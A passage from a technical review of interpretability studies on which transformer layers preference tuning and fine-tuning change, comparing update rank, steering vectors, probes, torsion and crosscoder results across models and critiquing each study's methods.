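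A little noise can change the rank. If the entries of $A$ become 1.96, 4.02, 1.08 and 1.96, its singular values are 5 and 0.1. The rank is now two, although the second piece accounts for only 0.04 per cent of the total squared size. Real updates contain many such weak pieces, so researchers need a rule for which ones to count.

Each matrix in the network has its own decomposition, so tuning could make a rank-one change in every one of a model's 32 layers. That change would be low-rank but spread through the full depth. Tuning could also make a full-rank change to one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and leave the other layers unchanged. Chaudhury's four-component reconstruction covered activations at only one layer, so it could not show how many layers tuning had changed.

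### Sparse updates with nearly full rank

Mukherjee and colleagues found similar shares of changed weights in nearly every layer. They also computed the rank of the updates in four tuned models, and the average for each model was between 99.2 and 99.8 per cent of the maximum. The highest average was for the DPO stage of Tülu 3 8B, which left 81.4 per cent of the weights unchanged. An update can be sparse and still have full rank, as matrix $B$ shows. If a fifth of the entries in a large matrix were changed at random, the update would almost always have full rank.

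They then repeated DPO while training only the weights that had changed the first time. The result matched full training on 94 per cent of the weights and averaged 41.9 on five tests, compared with 40.3 for full training. The trained weights lie in nearly every layer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a few layers would have been enough. DPO's changes are also not always sparse. It changed over 90 per cent of the weights in two models when the preference data differed more from what the model would write itself.

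Part of the sparsity comes from how computers store weights. Most released models use bf16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the number's size. Near 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012. At a learning rate of 0.0000005, a weight might need about 120 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes, even if training keeps a more precise copy. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) identifies the learning rate as the main factor behind the sparsity, since reinforcement learning normally uses lower rates than SFT.

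*The Path Not Taken* (2025) also criticises the fixed tolerance of 0.00001 that Mukherjee and colleagues used. Neighbouring bf16 values near 0.001 differ by less than this, so the tolerance hides some real changes. In a recount that allowed for bf16's spacing, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks still left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent for SFT.

Rounding also makes the even spread across layers less informative. Adam tends to move weights by similar amounts throughout the network, so layers with weights of similar size could show similar sparsity regardless of how much they contribute to the behaviour. *Learning to Foresee* (2026) transferred reinforcement-learning updates into one block of layers at a time and concluded that the updates useful for reasoning were mainly in the MLPs of middle layers.

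### How the choice of measure changes the rank

The near-maximal ranks also depend on counting weak directions. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared such counts with the stable rank,

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

which gives strong directions much more weight. Suppose an update has one singular value of 10 and 999 of 1. Counting every value above 1 per cent of the largest gives a rank of 1,000, while the stable rank is 11. Both describe the update correctly, because it has one strong direction and a long tail of weak ones.

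Altaf found this pattern after running DPO on an SFT version of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The weight change had 96.6 per cent of full rank when counting singular values above 1 per cent of the largest, close to the 99.6 per cent for random noise. Its stable rank was 5.3 per cent of the maximum, compared with 43.6 per cent for noise. These figures are averages over the attention and MLP matrices in all layers, so they don't show at what depth the change occurred.

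The concentration in a few directions wasn't specific to learning preferences. As a control, Altaf repeated DPO after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of the pairs, which left no consistent preference to learn. On new pairs, the original DPO model favoured the preferred response 65 per cent of the time, and the control did so 51 per cent of the time. Yet the control's stable rank was 5.5 per cent, almost the same as the original's. The strongest directions of the two updates also overlapped about as much as those of two ordinary DPO runs with different random seeds. Finding a few strong directions in an update therefore doesn't show that it encodes a simple preference.

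Updates of very different rank can also produce similar results. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports stable ranks of 60 to 103 for GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for reasoning, and about 1,100 for evolution strategies, which train a model by trying random changes to its weights.

### Separating the leading directions from the rest

To test what the strong directions do, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on the attention and MLP matrices and decomposed each matrix's update. The 16 strongest directions formed the "head" and the other 48 the "tail". Across 12 combinations of model, algorithm (including DPO and GRPO) and training data, a few directions grew much stronger during training while the weaker ones remained.

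The updates stayed far from rank one. In the reference run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the largest singular value rose from 0.0014 to 0.0170, but the entropy-based effective rank, which has a maximum of 64, fell only from 43.6 to 42.0.

The researchers trained two DPO adapters on tasks with answers that a program could check. The "direct" run favoured short tasks, such as extracting a piece of information, and the "deliberate" run favoured tasks with several steps. To see how each part affected behaviour, they loaded the head or the tail alone into the base model. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over two wordings of each task. The trap tasks were designed to expose shortcuts.

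| Run and test | Base model | Full adapter | Head alone | Tail alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, familiar tasks | 14.5 | 22.8 | 0.9 | 14.5 |
| Direct, unfamiliar tasks | 6.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| Direct, trap tasks | 29.2 | 50.0 | 13.2 | 28.9 |
| Deliberate, familiar tasks | 14.5 | 23.0 | 4.3 | 14.5 |
| Deliberate, unfamiliar tasks | 6.2 | 2.1 | 16.0 | 6.2 |
| Deliberate, trap tasks | 29.2 | 49.9 | 45.0 | 28.2 |

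Zhang and colleagues conclude that the head carries the dominant change in behaviour. It does change the model's behaviour much more than the tail does, but often in the wrong direction. On familiar tasks, the head alone performed far worse than the untuned model, while the full adapter performed better. The tail has almost no effect by itself but a large one when combined with its own head, so its contribution is easy to miss when the parts are tested separately. The head is also the larger part of the update, and comparing it with a random update of the same size would help to show how much of its effect comes from size alone.

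Swapping tails between the runs supports this dependence, because the deliberate run's tail could not replace the direct run's tail. With the swapped tail, the direct run's head scored within an average of 3.4 percentage points of the direct head alone, but 18.3 points away from the full direct adapter.

Training with only the head also produced lower accuracy than unrestricted training. After every training step, the researchers deleted all but the 16 strongest directions in each matrix. In the direct run, accuracy on familiar tasks reached 16.3 per cent, compared with 27.8 per cent for unrestricted training and 13.9 per cent for the base model in this experiment. In the deliberate run, it reached 19.8 per cent, compared with 32.5 per cent for unrestricted training. On unfamiliar tasks, both restricted models scored below the base model.

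The researchers suggest that the tail holds behaviour that applies only in some contexts. The deletion procedure could also explain part of the shortfall. Suppose a useful direction gains 0.1 in strength at each step, but 16 others are already stronger than that. Unrestricted training would bring its strength to 10 after 100 steps, whereas the procedure resets it to zero after each step. Training an ordinary LoRA adapter of rank 16, which can gradually change its directions, would help separate the two explanations.

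None of these experiments compares layers at different depths. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 168 attention and MLP matrices across its 24 layers, so the head in that model consists of up to 2,688 directions spread over the whole network. Loading the head in only some of the layers would test whether depth matters.

### The claim that DPO adds one direction in late layers

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that DPO mostly adds one fixed vector to a model's activations. Their argument starts from the last step of the network, where the model scores each possible next token $y$ by multiplying the final hidden state $h$ by that token's output vector $e_y$. For a preferred token $y_w$ and a rejected token $y_l$ after the same text, the preference margin is

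$$\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = h \cdot (e_{y_w} - e_{y_l}).$$

The term that makes the probabilities add up to 1 is the same for both tokens, so it cancels. Moving $h$ along $e_{y_w} - e_{y_l}$ increases the margin fastest.

This direction depends on the two tokens. Suppose "Sorry" is preferred to "Sure" in one pair and "Paris" to "Rome" in another, and the four output vectors are perpendicular to each other. The two directions are then perpendicular, and the changes have rank two. In a third pair, about a harmless request, "Sure" might be preferred to "Sorry", which exactly reverses the first direction. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) notes that the formula alone does not imply a common direction when the token pair varies. For whole responses, the formula is exact only where the two responses first diverge. After that point the model's input differs between the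 two responses, so there is no longer a single $h$.

The formula doesn't show which layers DPO changed either. A change anywhere in the network can affect the next token only through the final hidden state, so the same formula applies whether DPO changed layer 2 or layer 30.

The case for a common direction therefore depends on measurements. Raina and colleagues used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on two public preference datasets. They recorded the final hidden states for new prompts before and after training and averaged the differences to obtain a steering vector. Most differences had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with this average. Subtracting the vector from the tuned model's states brought its behaviour close to the original model's.

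This is good evidence of a large common shift, though the change is not strictly rank-one. At a cosine similarity of 0.94, about 12 per cent of a difference's squared length lies outside the shared direction, and the part that varies between prompts could strongly affect the choice of response. If the researchers measured the states at the end of each prompt, as their description suggests, the shift may also partly reflect a common way of starting an answer. In another experiment, they moved the base model's states along $e_{y_w} - e_{y_l}$. This is weaker evidence about what DPO learned, because moving the states in that direction raises the preferred token's score relative to the rejected one's by construction.

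They also applied SVD to the differences between the two models' activations at each layer. One direction dominated in layers 22 to 30 of Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. They conclude that DPO's effect is typically restricted to the last few layers. If they are right, this contradicts the case for a middle band, since even layer 22 is about two thirds of the way through the network.

A shift in the residual stream at a late layer doesn't establish that DPO acts there. The shift may come from earlier layers, like the offset that kept toxic neurons inactive in GPT-2 medium. Patching what each layer adds to the stream, or restoring the layer's original weights, would better test where DPO acts.

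### One trained vector at almost any layer

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) added one vector to the residual stream after a single layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained only that vector, leaving the model's weights unchanged. They trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. They repeated this for every layer and tested each version on six mathematics benchmarks.

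When sampling answers from its own probabilities, the model scored an average of 14.3 per cent before training and 43.8 per cent after full training. The next table shows results for some of the 28 layers, numbered from 0, with each gain given as a share of the gain from full training.

| Layer with the vector | Average score | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.1 | 71 |
| 7 | 37.3 | 78 |
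| 14 | 40.0 | 87 |
| 16 | 40.1 | 87 |
| 23 | 20.9 | 22 |
| 24 | 21.1 | 23 |
| 25 | 38.2 | 81 |
| 27 (last) | 29.4 | 51 |

A vector at any of 25 layers recovered at least 70 per cent of the gain. The middle layers did best, by a small margin. Sinii and colleagues traced the poor results at layers 23 and 24 to the normalisation step at the start of layer 25, so a sharp dip can come from a nearby operation rather than a lack of useful information.

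Success at one layer is therefore weak evidence that full training acts there. Suppose a researcher had tested only layer 14 and counted 70 per cent or more as success. Layer 14 would have passed, but so would nearly all the others. Even if the layer that full training relies on were certain to pass, the result would multiply the odds in favour of layer 14 by only about 1.1.

Always choosing the most probable token also produces some of the gain, without any training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 24.8 per cent this way, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 11.7 to 21.5 per cent, slightly above the 21.0 per cent from training a vector at layer 0. The best Llama vector, at layer 9, reached 24.7 per cent, compared with 26.4 per cent for full training.

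Vectors at different depths don't all work the same way. In Qwen, the last-layer vector mainly made the model begin its answer with "To", and adding that word to the prompt produced about three quarters of the vector's gain. The vector one layer earlier worked largely through the final MLP. Earlier vectors caused shifts that were nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers, so a later vector was not just an earlier one passed along the residual stream.

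Near the output, however, the shifts became more alike. At the final layer, vectors from every layer except the last produced average shifts with cosine similarities of at least 0.75. This weakens the D-STEER argument for a late location, because intervening in an early layer can produce a common direction near the end of the network.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*. They trained models to imitate versions of themselves that had gone through reinforcement learning. With one fixed vector in each of a chosen set of layers, the models recovered over 85 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning on most tasks. When the researchers changed only one layer, fixed vectors worked well at low and middle depths but poorly near the output, while LoRA or full training of the layer worked at all the depths they tested.

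Cai and colleagues improved the weak late-layer results by letting the vector's strength vary from token to token while keeping its direction fixed. The weakness therefore came from using a fixed vector rather than from the layers themselves. Few layers remain after a late vector to adapt its effect to the text, a problem shared with training only the top layer. A fixed vector could make early or middle layers look more important because it works better there.

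The direction was not unique either. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors on science questions, one after another, with each set perpendicular to the earlier ones at every layer. Used alone, the first set reached 67.5 per cent accuracy and the eighth reached 62.0 per cent. Finding one direction that works therefore does not show that ordinary training uses it.

These vectors were learned from rewards that a program can check, or from models trained on such rewards, rather than from human preferences. Human preferences may be harder to reproduce with a fixed vector, because people can prefer refusal on one prompt and compliance on the next.

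## How the depth profile varies with model family, size, dataset and algorithm

Studies that find the effects of preference tuning at different depths usually also differ in their models, training data, algorithms and measurement methods. Applying one method to several models makes it easier to find out which of these differences matters. For example, in Zhang and Dong's experiment with windows of layers, DPO on the same preference data worked best at a greater relative depth in Qwen2.5-7B than in Llama-3.1-8B. Two models are too few to tell whether architecture, pretraining or something else explains the difference.

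### One measure in four model pairs

Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026), in *MENTIS*, compared four models before and after preference tuning: OLMo-2-7B, Tülu-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They analysed 32 layers in each. Their main measure, which they call torsion, describes how the activations turn from one layer to the next.

Take a text of $T$ tokens, and let $C_l$ contain the activations after layer $l$, with one row per token and each column's average subtracted. The measure is

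$$M_l = \frac{1}{T}\, C_l^{\top} C_{l+1}, \qquad S_l = \frac{M_l - M_l^{\top}}{2}, \qquad \tau_l = \lVert S_l \rVert_F ,$$

where the last step takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Each entry of $M_l$ measures how strongly one coordinate after layer $l$ varies together with another coordinate one layer later. With only two coordinates, one entry relates the first coordinate to the later value of the second, and another relates the second to the later value of the first. $S_l$ contains half the difference between these two entries, so they cancel if they are equal. A rotation makes them unequal. If they are 1.5 and 0.5, for example, $S_l$ contains +0.5 and −0.5, and $\tau_l$ is 0.71.

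Saha and colleagues calculated $\tau_l$ for both versions of each model and looked for the layer where it had risen most. They used prompts from LITMUS, a benchmark of 20,439 safe and unsafe prompts about values such as justice and peace.

| Model | Peak layer | Standard deviation over prompts | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 29.6 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 30.1 | 1.1 | 0.94 |
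| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3 | 13.4 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.2 | 3.1 | 0.44 |

The peak layer barely changes from prompt to prompt in OLMo and Tülu. It varies more in Mistral but stays in the middle of the network. In Llama, very few prompts may peak near the reported average. If two thirds of the prompts peaked at layer 30 and one third at layer 1, the mean would be 20.3 and the standard deviation 13.7, almost exactly the published values, yet no prompt would peak near layer 20. Whatever the distribution, at most about a fifth of the prompts can peak close to layer 20, provided the standard deviation was calculated across individual prompts. The Llama result is therefore not evidence that tuning acts about two thirds of the way up the network.

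A more basic problem with the Llama and Mistral results is that the paper's appendix lists the same checkpoint as both the untuned and the tuned model (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for Llama and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 for Mistral). Comparing a model with itself should show no difference, and when the researchers tested this, the shifts stayed below 0.0001. The shifts reported for Llama and Mistral are at least 16 times as large, so the researchers probably compared different checkpoints and listed them wrongly. If so, it is unclear which training stages the two peaks describe.

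The appendix lists the SFT and DPO checkpoints for OLMo, so comparing them isolates preference tuning. The late, stable peak for this pair is the most informative result in the table, although it shows only where the activations changed most as measured by torsion. Torsion does not identify the layers whose weights caused the change. The researchers did not test whether the peak layers affect behaviour, and they recommend patching or ablating those layers as the next step.

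The formula may also favour late layers. Doubling every activation quadruples $\tau_l$ even if the directions stay the same, and the residual stream usually grows as layers add to it. The same proportional change therefore has a larger effect on $\tau_l$ near the output. The researchers report baseline torsion of about 0.97 to 0.99, which suggests that they rescaled the values somehow, but their definition includes no such step. Tuning raised torsion by 0.002 to 0.008, less than 1 per cent of the baseline. They also define the peak in two ways, from the signed difference and from its absolute value. Under the first definition, a layer where tuning sharply reduced torsion could never be the peak.

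### Architecture or training recipe

Saha and colleagues conclude that the depth of the change depends on architecture. They point out that the change peaks at nearly the same depth in OLMo and Tülu, which have similar architectures but different post-training.

The late peaks in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 could come from their post-training recipe rather than their architecture. Tülu 3 8B started from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, so the two share an architecture and pretraining. Yet Tülu's peak is about ten layers later than Llama's average and matches that of OLMo 2, which was pretrained separately. Ai2 produced both Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, using similar post-training methods.

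This reading is also tentative because of the uncertainty about the Llama checkpoints, and because the paper describes Llama's training as "RLHF-style" and the other three models' as "DPO-style", although Meta used DPO for Llama 3.1. A clearer test would train several base models with one recipe, and one base model with several recipes, to see whether the peak moves with the model, the recipe or both.

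### Six algorithms on three models

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They trained SmolLM3-3B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on versions of UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses rated by an AI model. They trained each model with six methods, of which DPO, PPO, GRPO and ORPO appear in earlier experiments. The other two are SimPO (simple preference optimization), which drops DPO's reference model, and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable.

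To find where each model represented the preference, they trained a linear probe at every layer on 10,000 pairs of responses. If $x_c$ and $x_r$ are the residual streams for the chosen and rejected responses, the probe looks for a direction $w$ that makes

$$w \cdot (x_c - x_r)$$

positive. The researchers also gave it each difference with the sign reversed, labelled as the opposite class, so that it could not succeed by always giving the same answer.

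The table shows the layer where the probe was most accurate and the probe's accuracy at that layer, in per cent. SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B have 36 layers, and Llama-3.2-3B has 28.

| Training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19 (76.6) | 11 (84.4) | 24 (89.0) |
| DPO | 18 (76.7) | 13 (80.3) | 20 (84.7) |
| SimPO | 18 (76.6) | 11 (84.6) | 24 (89.1) |
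| PPO | 18 (76.6) | 11 (84.7) | 22 (89.0) |
| GRPO | 19 (81.8) | 13 (94.6) | 20 (94.8) |
| KTO | 22 (92.2) | 24 (95.8) | 25 (97.0) |
| ORPO | 18 (76.9) | 25 (78.6) | 22 (85.4) |

The starting models already differ considerably, with best layers at relative depths of 0.53, 0.39 and 0.67. PPO and SimPO changed little in any of them. Much of the variation in the table therefore predates this round of training, and a researcher who probed only the tuned models could easily misattribute it to the algorithm.

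Shifts of two or three layers in the best layer mean little. In Qwen, PPO moved the best layer from 24 to 22 without changing the accuracy, which suggests that several neighbouring layers do about equally well. For six of the 18 tuned models, the best layer differs by one to three layers between tables in the paper. The paper describes choosing the layer by accuracy in one place and by AUROC (a measure of how well a classifier ranks examples) in another, which may explain some of these differences.

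Larger jumps are possible because the accuracy curves have two peaks, one in the early-middle layers and one in the middle-late layers. If a probe reaches 84 per cent at layer 11 and 83 per cent at layer 24, and training lowers the first figure by two points without changing the second, the best layer jumps by 13 layers. Reporting only the best layer can therefore make a small change in accuracy look like a large shift in depth.

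ORPO's effect on Llama may be of this kind. The best layer moved from 11 to 25, but the best accuracy fell from 84.4 to 78.6 per cent, so layer 11 must have lost at least 5.8 points, whether or not layer 25 improved. The training also badly damaged the model, whose average MT-Bench score fell from 6.33 to 2.12. Qwen's fell from 7.35 to 5.41 after ORPO. Sinha and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high for ORPO as for DPO, SimPO and KTO, so an excessive learning rate may explain these results, rather than ORPO itself.

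KTO was the only method that moved the best layer later in all three models, by 3, 13 and 1 layers, and it also gave the highest probe accuracy in each. The researchers suggest this is because KTO penalises bad responses more heavily than it rewards good ones, but their settings weight the two equally, at 1.0 each. The test data could also explain the results. The researchers probed each model on the version of UltraFeedback that matched its training method, and only KTO had its own version, made of separately labelled responses. If its chosen and rejected examples answered different prompts, the probe could have used differences unrelated to response quality. Probing every model on the same pairs would settle whether the test data caused KTO's results.

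Differences in training data can't explain every difference between algorithms. PPO and GRPO shared a version of the dataset, yet in Llama the probe reached 84.7 per cent accuracy after PPO and 94.6 per cent after GRPO. DPO and SimPO also shared data, but only DPO lowered the accuracy in Llama and Qwen. These contrasts suggest that the objective or its settings affected how easily a linear probe could read the preference, but they don't show at which layers GRPO acted.

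Two details of the probing procedure affect how far to trust the accuracies. According to the appendix, the activations came from the final token of the prompt. If the prompt ended before the response began, the chosen and rejected activations would be identical and no probe could separate them, so "prompt" here presumably includes the response. The reversed copies could also cause leakage. If a difference is in the training set and its reversed copy is in the test set, the probe has in effect been trained on the answer. Keeping both copies in the same fold prevents this, but the researchers do not say whether they did so.

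The training setup limits how far the comparison applies to preference tuning in general. All three starting models had already been through post-training, so the experiment measures the effect of an additional round. The LoRA adapters changed only attention weights, so the MLP weights stayed fixed. Sinha and colleagues state that they did no patching or ablation and that their evidence is not causal.

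### Features before and after each algorithm

The researchers also trained crosscoders, which describe the activations of two models with a common set of features. For each input, a crosscoder activates a small number of features and uses them to reconstruct both models' activations. Each feature $i$ has one output vector for the starting model, $b_i$, and another for the tuned model, $a_i$. The share of the feature that belongs to the tuned model is

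$$\rho_i = \frac{\lVert a_i\rVert}{\lVert a_i\rVert + \lVert b_i\rVert}.$$

A value near 0 means only the starting model uses the feature, and a value near 1 means only the tuned model does. At 0.5, both models use it equally strongly, and the angle between the two vectors shows whether training has changed the feature's direction.

Sinha and colleagues report that most features survived all six methods. DPO redirected many of the shared features and ORPO weakened them, while KTO kept much of the original structure and added features that helped separate the responses. They conclude that algorithms with similar aims can change a model's representations in different ways.

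The crosscoders can't locate the change, however, because each covers only the best probe layer and its two neighbours. In Llama, these were layers 10 to 12 for PPO and 24 to 26 for ORPO. Features differ between those depths even within one model, so the comparison mixes the effects of algorithm and depth. Training a crosscoder at the same layers for every algorithm would separate the two effects.

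The classification rule is also hard to defend. In 17 of the 18 runs, a feature counted as exclusive to the tuned model if $\rho_i$ exceeded 0.5. A feature with vectors of length 1.01 in the tuned model and 1.00 in the other would count as exclusive, although the two models use it almost equally. For ORPO in Llama, the threshold was 0.78, so its counts can't be compared with the others. Between 94 and 97 per cent of the crosscoders' features were inactive by the end of training, so the results describe only the remaining 3 to 6 per cent.

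### Model size

Relative depth would be a natural scale for comparing models of different sizes if effects stayed at the same fraction of the network's depth. If they instead stayed a fixed number of layers from the input or output, their relative depth would change as models got deeper.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied how a model chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. They report that the components behind this choice stay at a relative depth of 0.6 to 0.7 across model sizes. They patched activations between prompts with different time horizons, not between models from before and after tuning. The result therefore locates an existing preference but doesn't show whether preference tuning created it, strengthened it or left it unchanged.

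Most of their experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers numbered from 0. In one set of patches, the four components with the largest effects were the attention parts of layers 24 and 21 (relative depths 0.69 and 0.61) and, later in the network, the MLPs of layers 35 and 31 (1.00 and 0.89). The researchers locate the preference in layers 17 to 35, which make up just over half the network.

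Other methods gave different depths in the same model. A probe separated short-term from long-term choices best at layer 26, with 99.2 per cent accuracy, while adding a direction to the residual stream changed the model's choices most reliably at layers 19 to 22. When the task was to classify a goal as short-term or long-term rather than to choose between rewards, patching also identified MLPs in layers 8 to 11. The depth therefore varied from about 0.25 to 1.00 within one model, depending on the method and the task. A single method could still give a stable depth across model sizes, but that stability would apply only to that method's result.

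Probes can also detect properties unrelated to preferences in this region. Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained probes for the reliability of a chain of reasoning and found accuracies above 95 per cent from layer 19 to layer 31. Middle and upper layers hold a great deal of information about a text the model has processed, so a preference that appears there may be only one of many properties the model has computed by that point.

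Zhang and Dong's DPO experiments compare model sizes more directly, because they measure the effect of training. As Qwen2.5 models grew from 3 to 14 billion parameters, training only the middle third of the layers came closer to matching the reduction in loss from training all of them. DPO's effects may have become more concentrated, but the best window of layers could also have moved from the upper end of the middle third towards its centre. Distinguishing these explanations would require the full sweep of windows at every size.

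The other comparisons can't separate size from family. Saha and colleagues deliberately kept to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Sinha and colleagues used one size from each family. The methods and training recipes also differ too much to support the conclusion that the effect moves to later layers as models get larger, although Chaudhury located it at layer 8 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama and the peaks in 7- and 8-billion-parameter models came late.

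### Training data

The largest comparison of training data concerns SFT. For *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took 1,000 or 20,000 examples from each of ten datasets, which covered general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks, and trained with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

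Across training runs, weight changes correlated most strongly with improvements in the model's accuracy at a relative depth of about 0.6. The weights changed more towards the output, so the layers that changed most were not the ones whose changes correlated best with improvement.

For example, suppose three training runs improve accuracy by 0, 2 and 4 points. The weights of a top layer change by 10.0, 10.1 and 10.0, while those of a middle layer change by 1, 2 and 3. The middle layer's changes correlate perfectly with the improvement, while the top layer's don't correlate with it at all, even though they are much larger.

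The same example shows why the correlation doesn't measure importance. The top layer's change of about 10 might be essential in all three runs and still have a correlation of zero because it hardly varies. A useful dataset could also cause larger changes in the middle layers without those changes producing the improvement. Freezing the layers around 0.6, or restoring their original weights after training, would test whether the improvement depends on them. In the SFT experiment that trained one segment at a time, the best segment was lower, in the second fifth of the network, so 0.6 may not be a general optimum.

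Harada and colleagues found other signs of a change around the same depth. In the middle layers, weight changes were most similar across models. They also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations, which is roughly the number of independent ways the activations vary from text to text. Fine-tuning barely affected this dimension in the lower half of the network but raised it sharply from a relative depth of about 0.6 onward. Since the residual stream carries changes upward, the higher dimension in the last layers may come from changes made in lower layers.

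Harada and colleagues recorded the log-likelihoods that 757 fine-tuned models assigned on the same 1,950 test questions. When they mapped the results in two dimensions, the models clustered almost perfectly by family and only weakly by training dataset. They conclude that the base model matters more than the fine-tuning data.

That conclusion holds for the models' overall predictions, but it is not very surprising. Models tuned from the same checkpoint on a few thousand examples share nearly everything they learned in pretraining, so they should resemble one another whatever the examples were. Subtracting each base model's log-likelihoods before drawing the map could isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The map also doesn't show which layers changed, because two datasets could produce similar predictions by changing different ones.

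Alpaca and UltraChat, two collections of general instructions, improved performance on most benchmarks, while FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, lowered it on most. How well two datasets complemented each other varied by model. Performance improved most when the training text was already fairly predictable to the base model. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO changed many more weights when the preference data differed from what the model would write itself. The match between data and model may therefore affect how much tuning changes the model, but neither result shows that it affects which layers change.

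Some evidence suggests that the depth profile depends on the dataset. Laubrock traced changes in authorship judgements to weights in early layers and changes in truth judgements to weights in middle layers. In the refusal transplants, the benchmark affected the order in which the search chose blocks after the first. The prompts used for measurement can matter too. In all four of Saha and colleagues' models, the average shift in torsion was 43 to 75 per cent larger on safe prompts than on unsafe ones, so a test set with a different mix of prompts could produce a different average profile from the same pair of models.

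For preference tuning, a direct test would start several DPO runs from one SFT checkpoint, training some on helpfulness pairs and others on harmlessness pairs. Every run would use the same number of pairs and the same training settings, and researchers could compare the depth profiles on both kinds of test prompt. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much the profile varies when the data stay the same.

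### The results on one scale

The next table gives the main results as relative depth, counting the first layer as 1. Where a paper does not specify whether its layer numbering starts at 0, the table uses the printed labels unchanged, so those values could be up to 0.04 too low.

| Study and model | What the depth refers to | Training | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhury, Llama-3.2-1B | Layer selected by regression | SFT and DPO together | 0.56 |
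| Zong and colleagues, RealSafe 7B | First MLP block chosen for refusal | Safety SFT | 0.32–0.43 |
| Zong and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | First MLP block chosen for refusal | Mainly safety SFT | 0.28–0.38 |
| Zhang and Dong, Qwen2.5-7B | Best window for training | DPO | 0.50–0.79 |
| Zhang and Dong, Llama-3.1-8B | Best window for training | DPO | 0.22–0.53 |
| Raina and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Layers where one direction dominates the activation change | DPO | 0.69–0.94 |
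| Saha and colleagues, OLMo-2-7B | Largest rise in torsion | DPO | 0.93 |
| Saha and colleagues, Tülu-3-8B | Largest rise in torsion | Preference tuning | 0.94 |
| Saha and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Largest rise in torsion (unstable) | Unclear | 0.63 |
| Saha and colleagues, Mistral-7B | Largest rise in torsion | Unclear | 0.44 |
| Sinha and colleagues, SmolLM3-3B | Best probe layer after tuning | Six preference methods | 0.50–0.61 |
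| Sinha and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | Best probe layer after tuning | Six preference methods | 0.39–0.89 |
| Sinha and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Best probe layer after tuning | Six preference methods | 0.56–0.69 |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues, several sizes | Components behind a preference | No comparison with an untuned model | 0.6–0.7 |
| Harada and colleagues, models of about 7–9B | Weight change that best predicts improvement | SFT | About 0.6 |

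In these studies, "middle" refers to very different depths. Chaudhury's middle layer is at a relative depth of 0.56, outside the block from 0.28 to 0.43 that Zong and colleagues call middle. Zhang and Dong's best windows together run from 0.22 to 0.79, more than half of the network.

Differences between families explain only part of this spread. Llama-3.1-8B and Tülu-3-8B share the same architecture and pretraining, yet their results range from 0.22 to 0.94. The lowest values come from training or copying weights, and the highest from comparing activations. Changes in lower layers would produce this order if they build up in the residual stream, but the models in these rows also went through different training.

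## What one pair of models can and cannot show

Most of the studies that disagree about how the effects are spread across layers tested only a few model pairs. Chaudhury tested one model pair on 80 pairs of responses. Using 8,000 would have described that model pair more precisely but added no information about any other, because each pair of responses is another measurement of the same two models.

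Suppose a researcher wants the average relative depth at which the effect peaks across model pairs. Let $\sigma_M$ be the standard deviation of the true peak depth between model pairs, and $\sigma_P$ the standard deviation of the measurements from single prompts within a pair. With $n$ model pairs and $m$ prompts for each, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_M^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{nm}} .$$

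If the standard deviation is $\sigma_M = 0.15$ between model pairs and $\sigma_P = 0.30$ between prompts within a pair, one model pair and 80 prompts give a standard error of 0.154. Using 8,000 prompts lowers it only to 0.150. Spreading 80 measurements over ten model pairs, with eight prompts each, lowers it to 0.058. A study of one model pair can't estimate $\sigma_M$, so its error bars leave out the largest source of uncertainty in this example.

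Saha and colleagues drew on a benchmark of 20,439 prompts but had only four model pairs. In their prompt-level tests, they treated each prompt as a separate observation, so those tests support conclusions about these four pairs, not about preference tuning in general. Laubrock instead based his main test on model families. He averaged 18 comparisons between base and post-trained models, from six families and three sets of texts, into one mean per family. In this test, the decline in authorship judgements had a p-value of 0.012. An alternative analysis with 17 degrees of freedom gave 0.003, which he considers probably too optimistic for six families.

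### How many pairs a general claim needs

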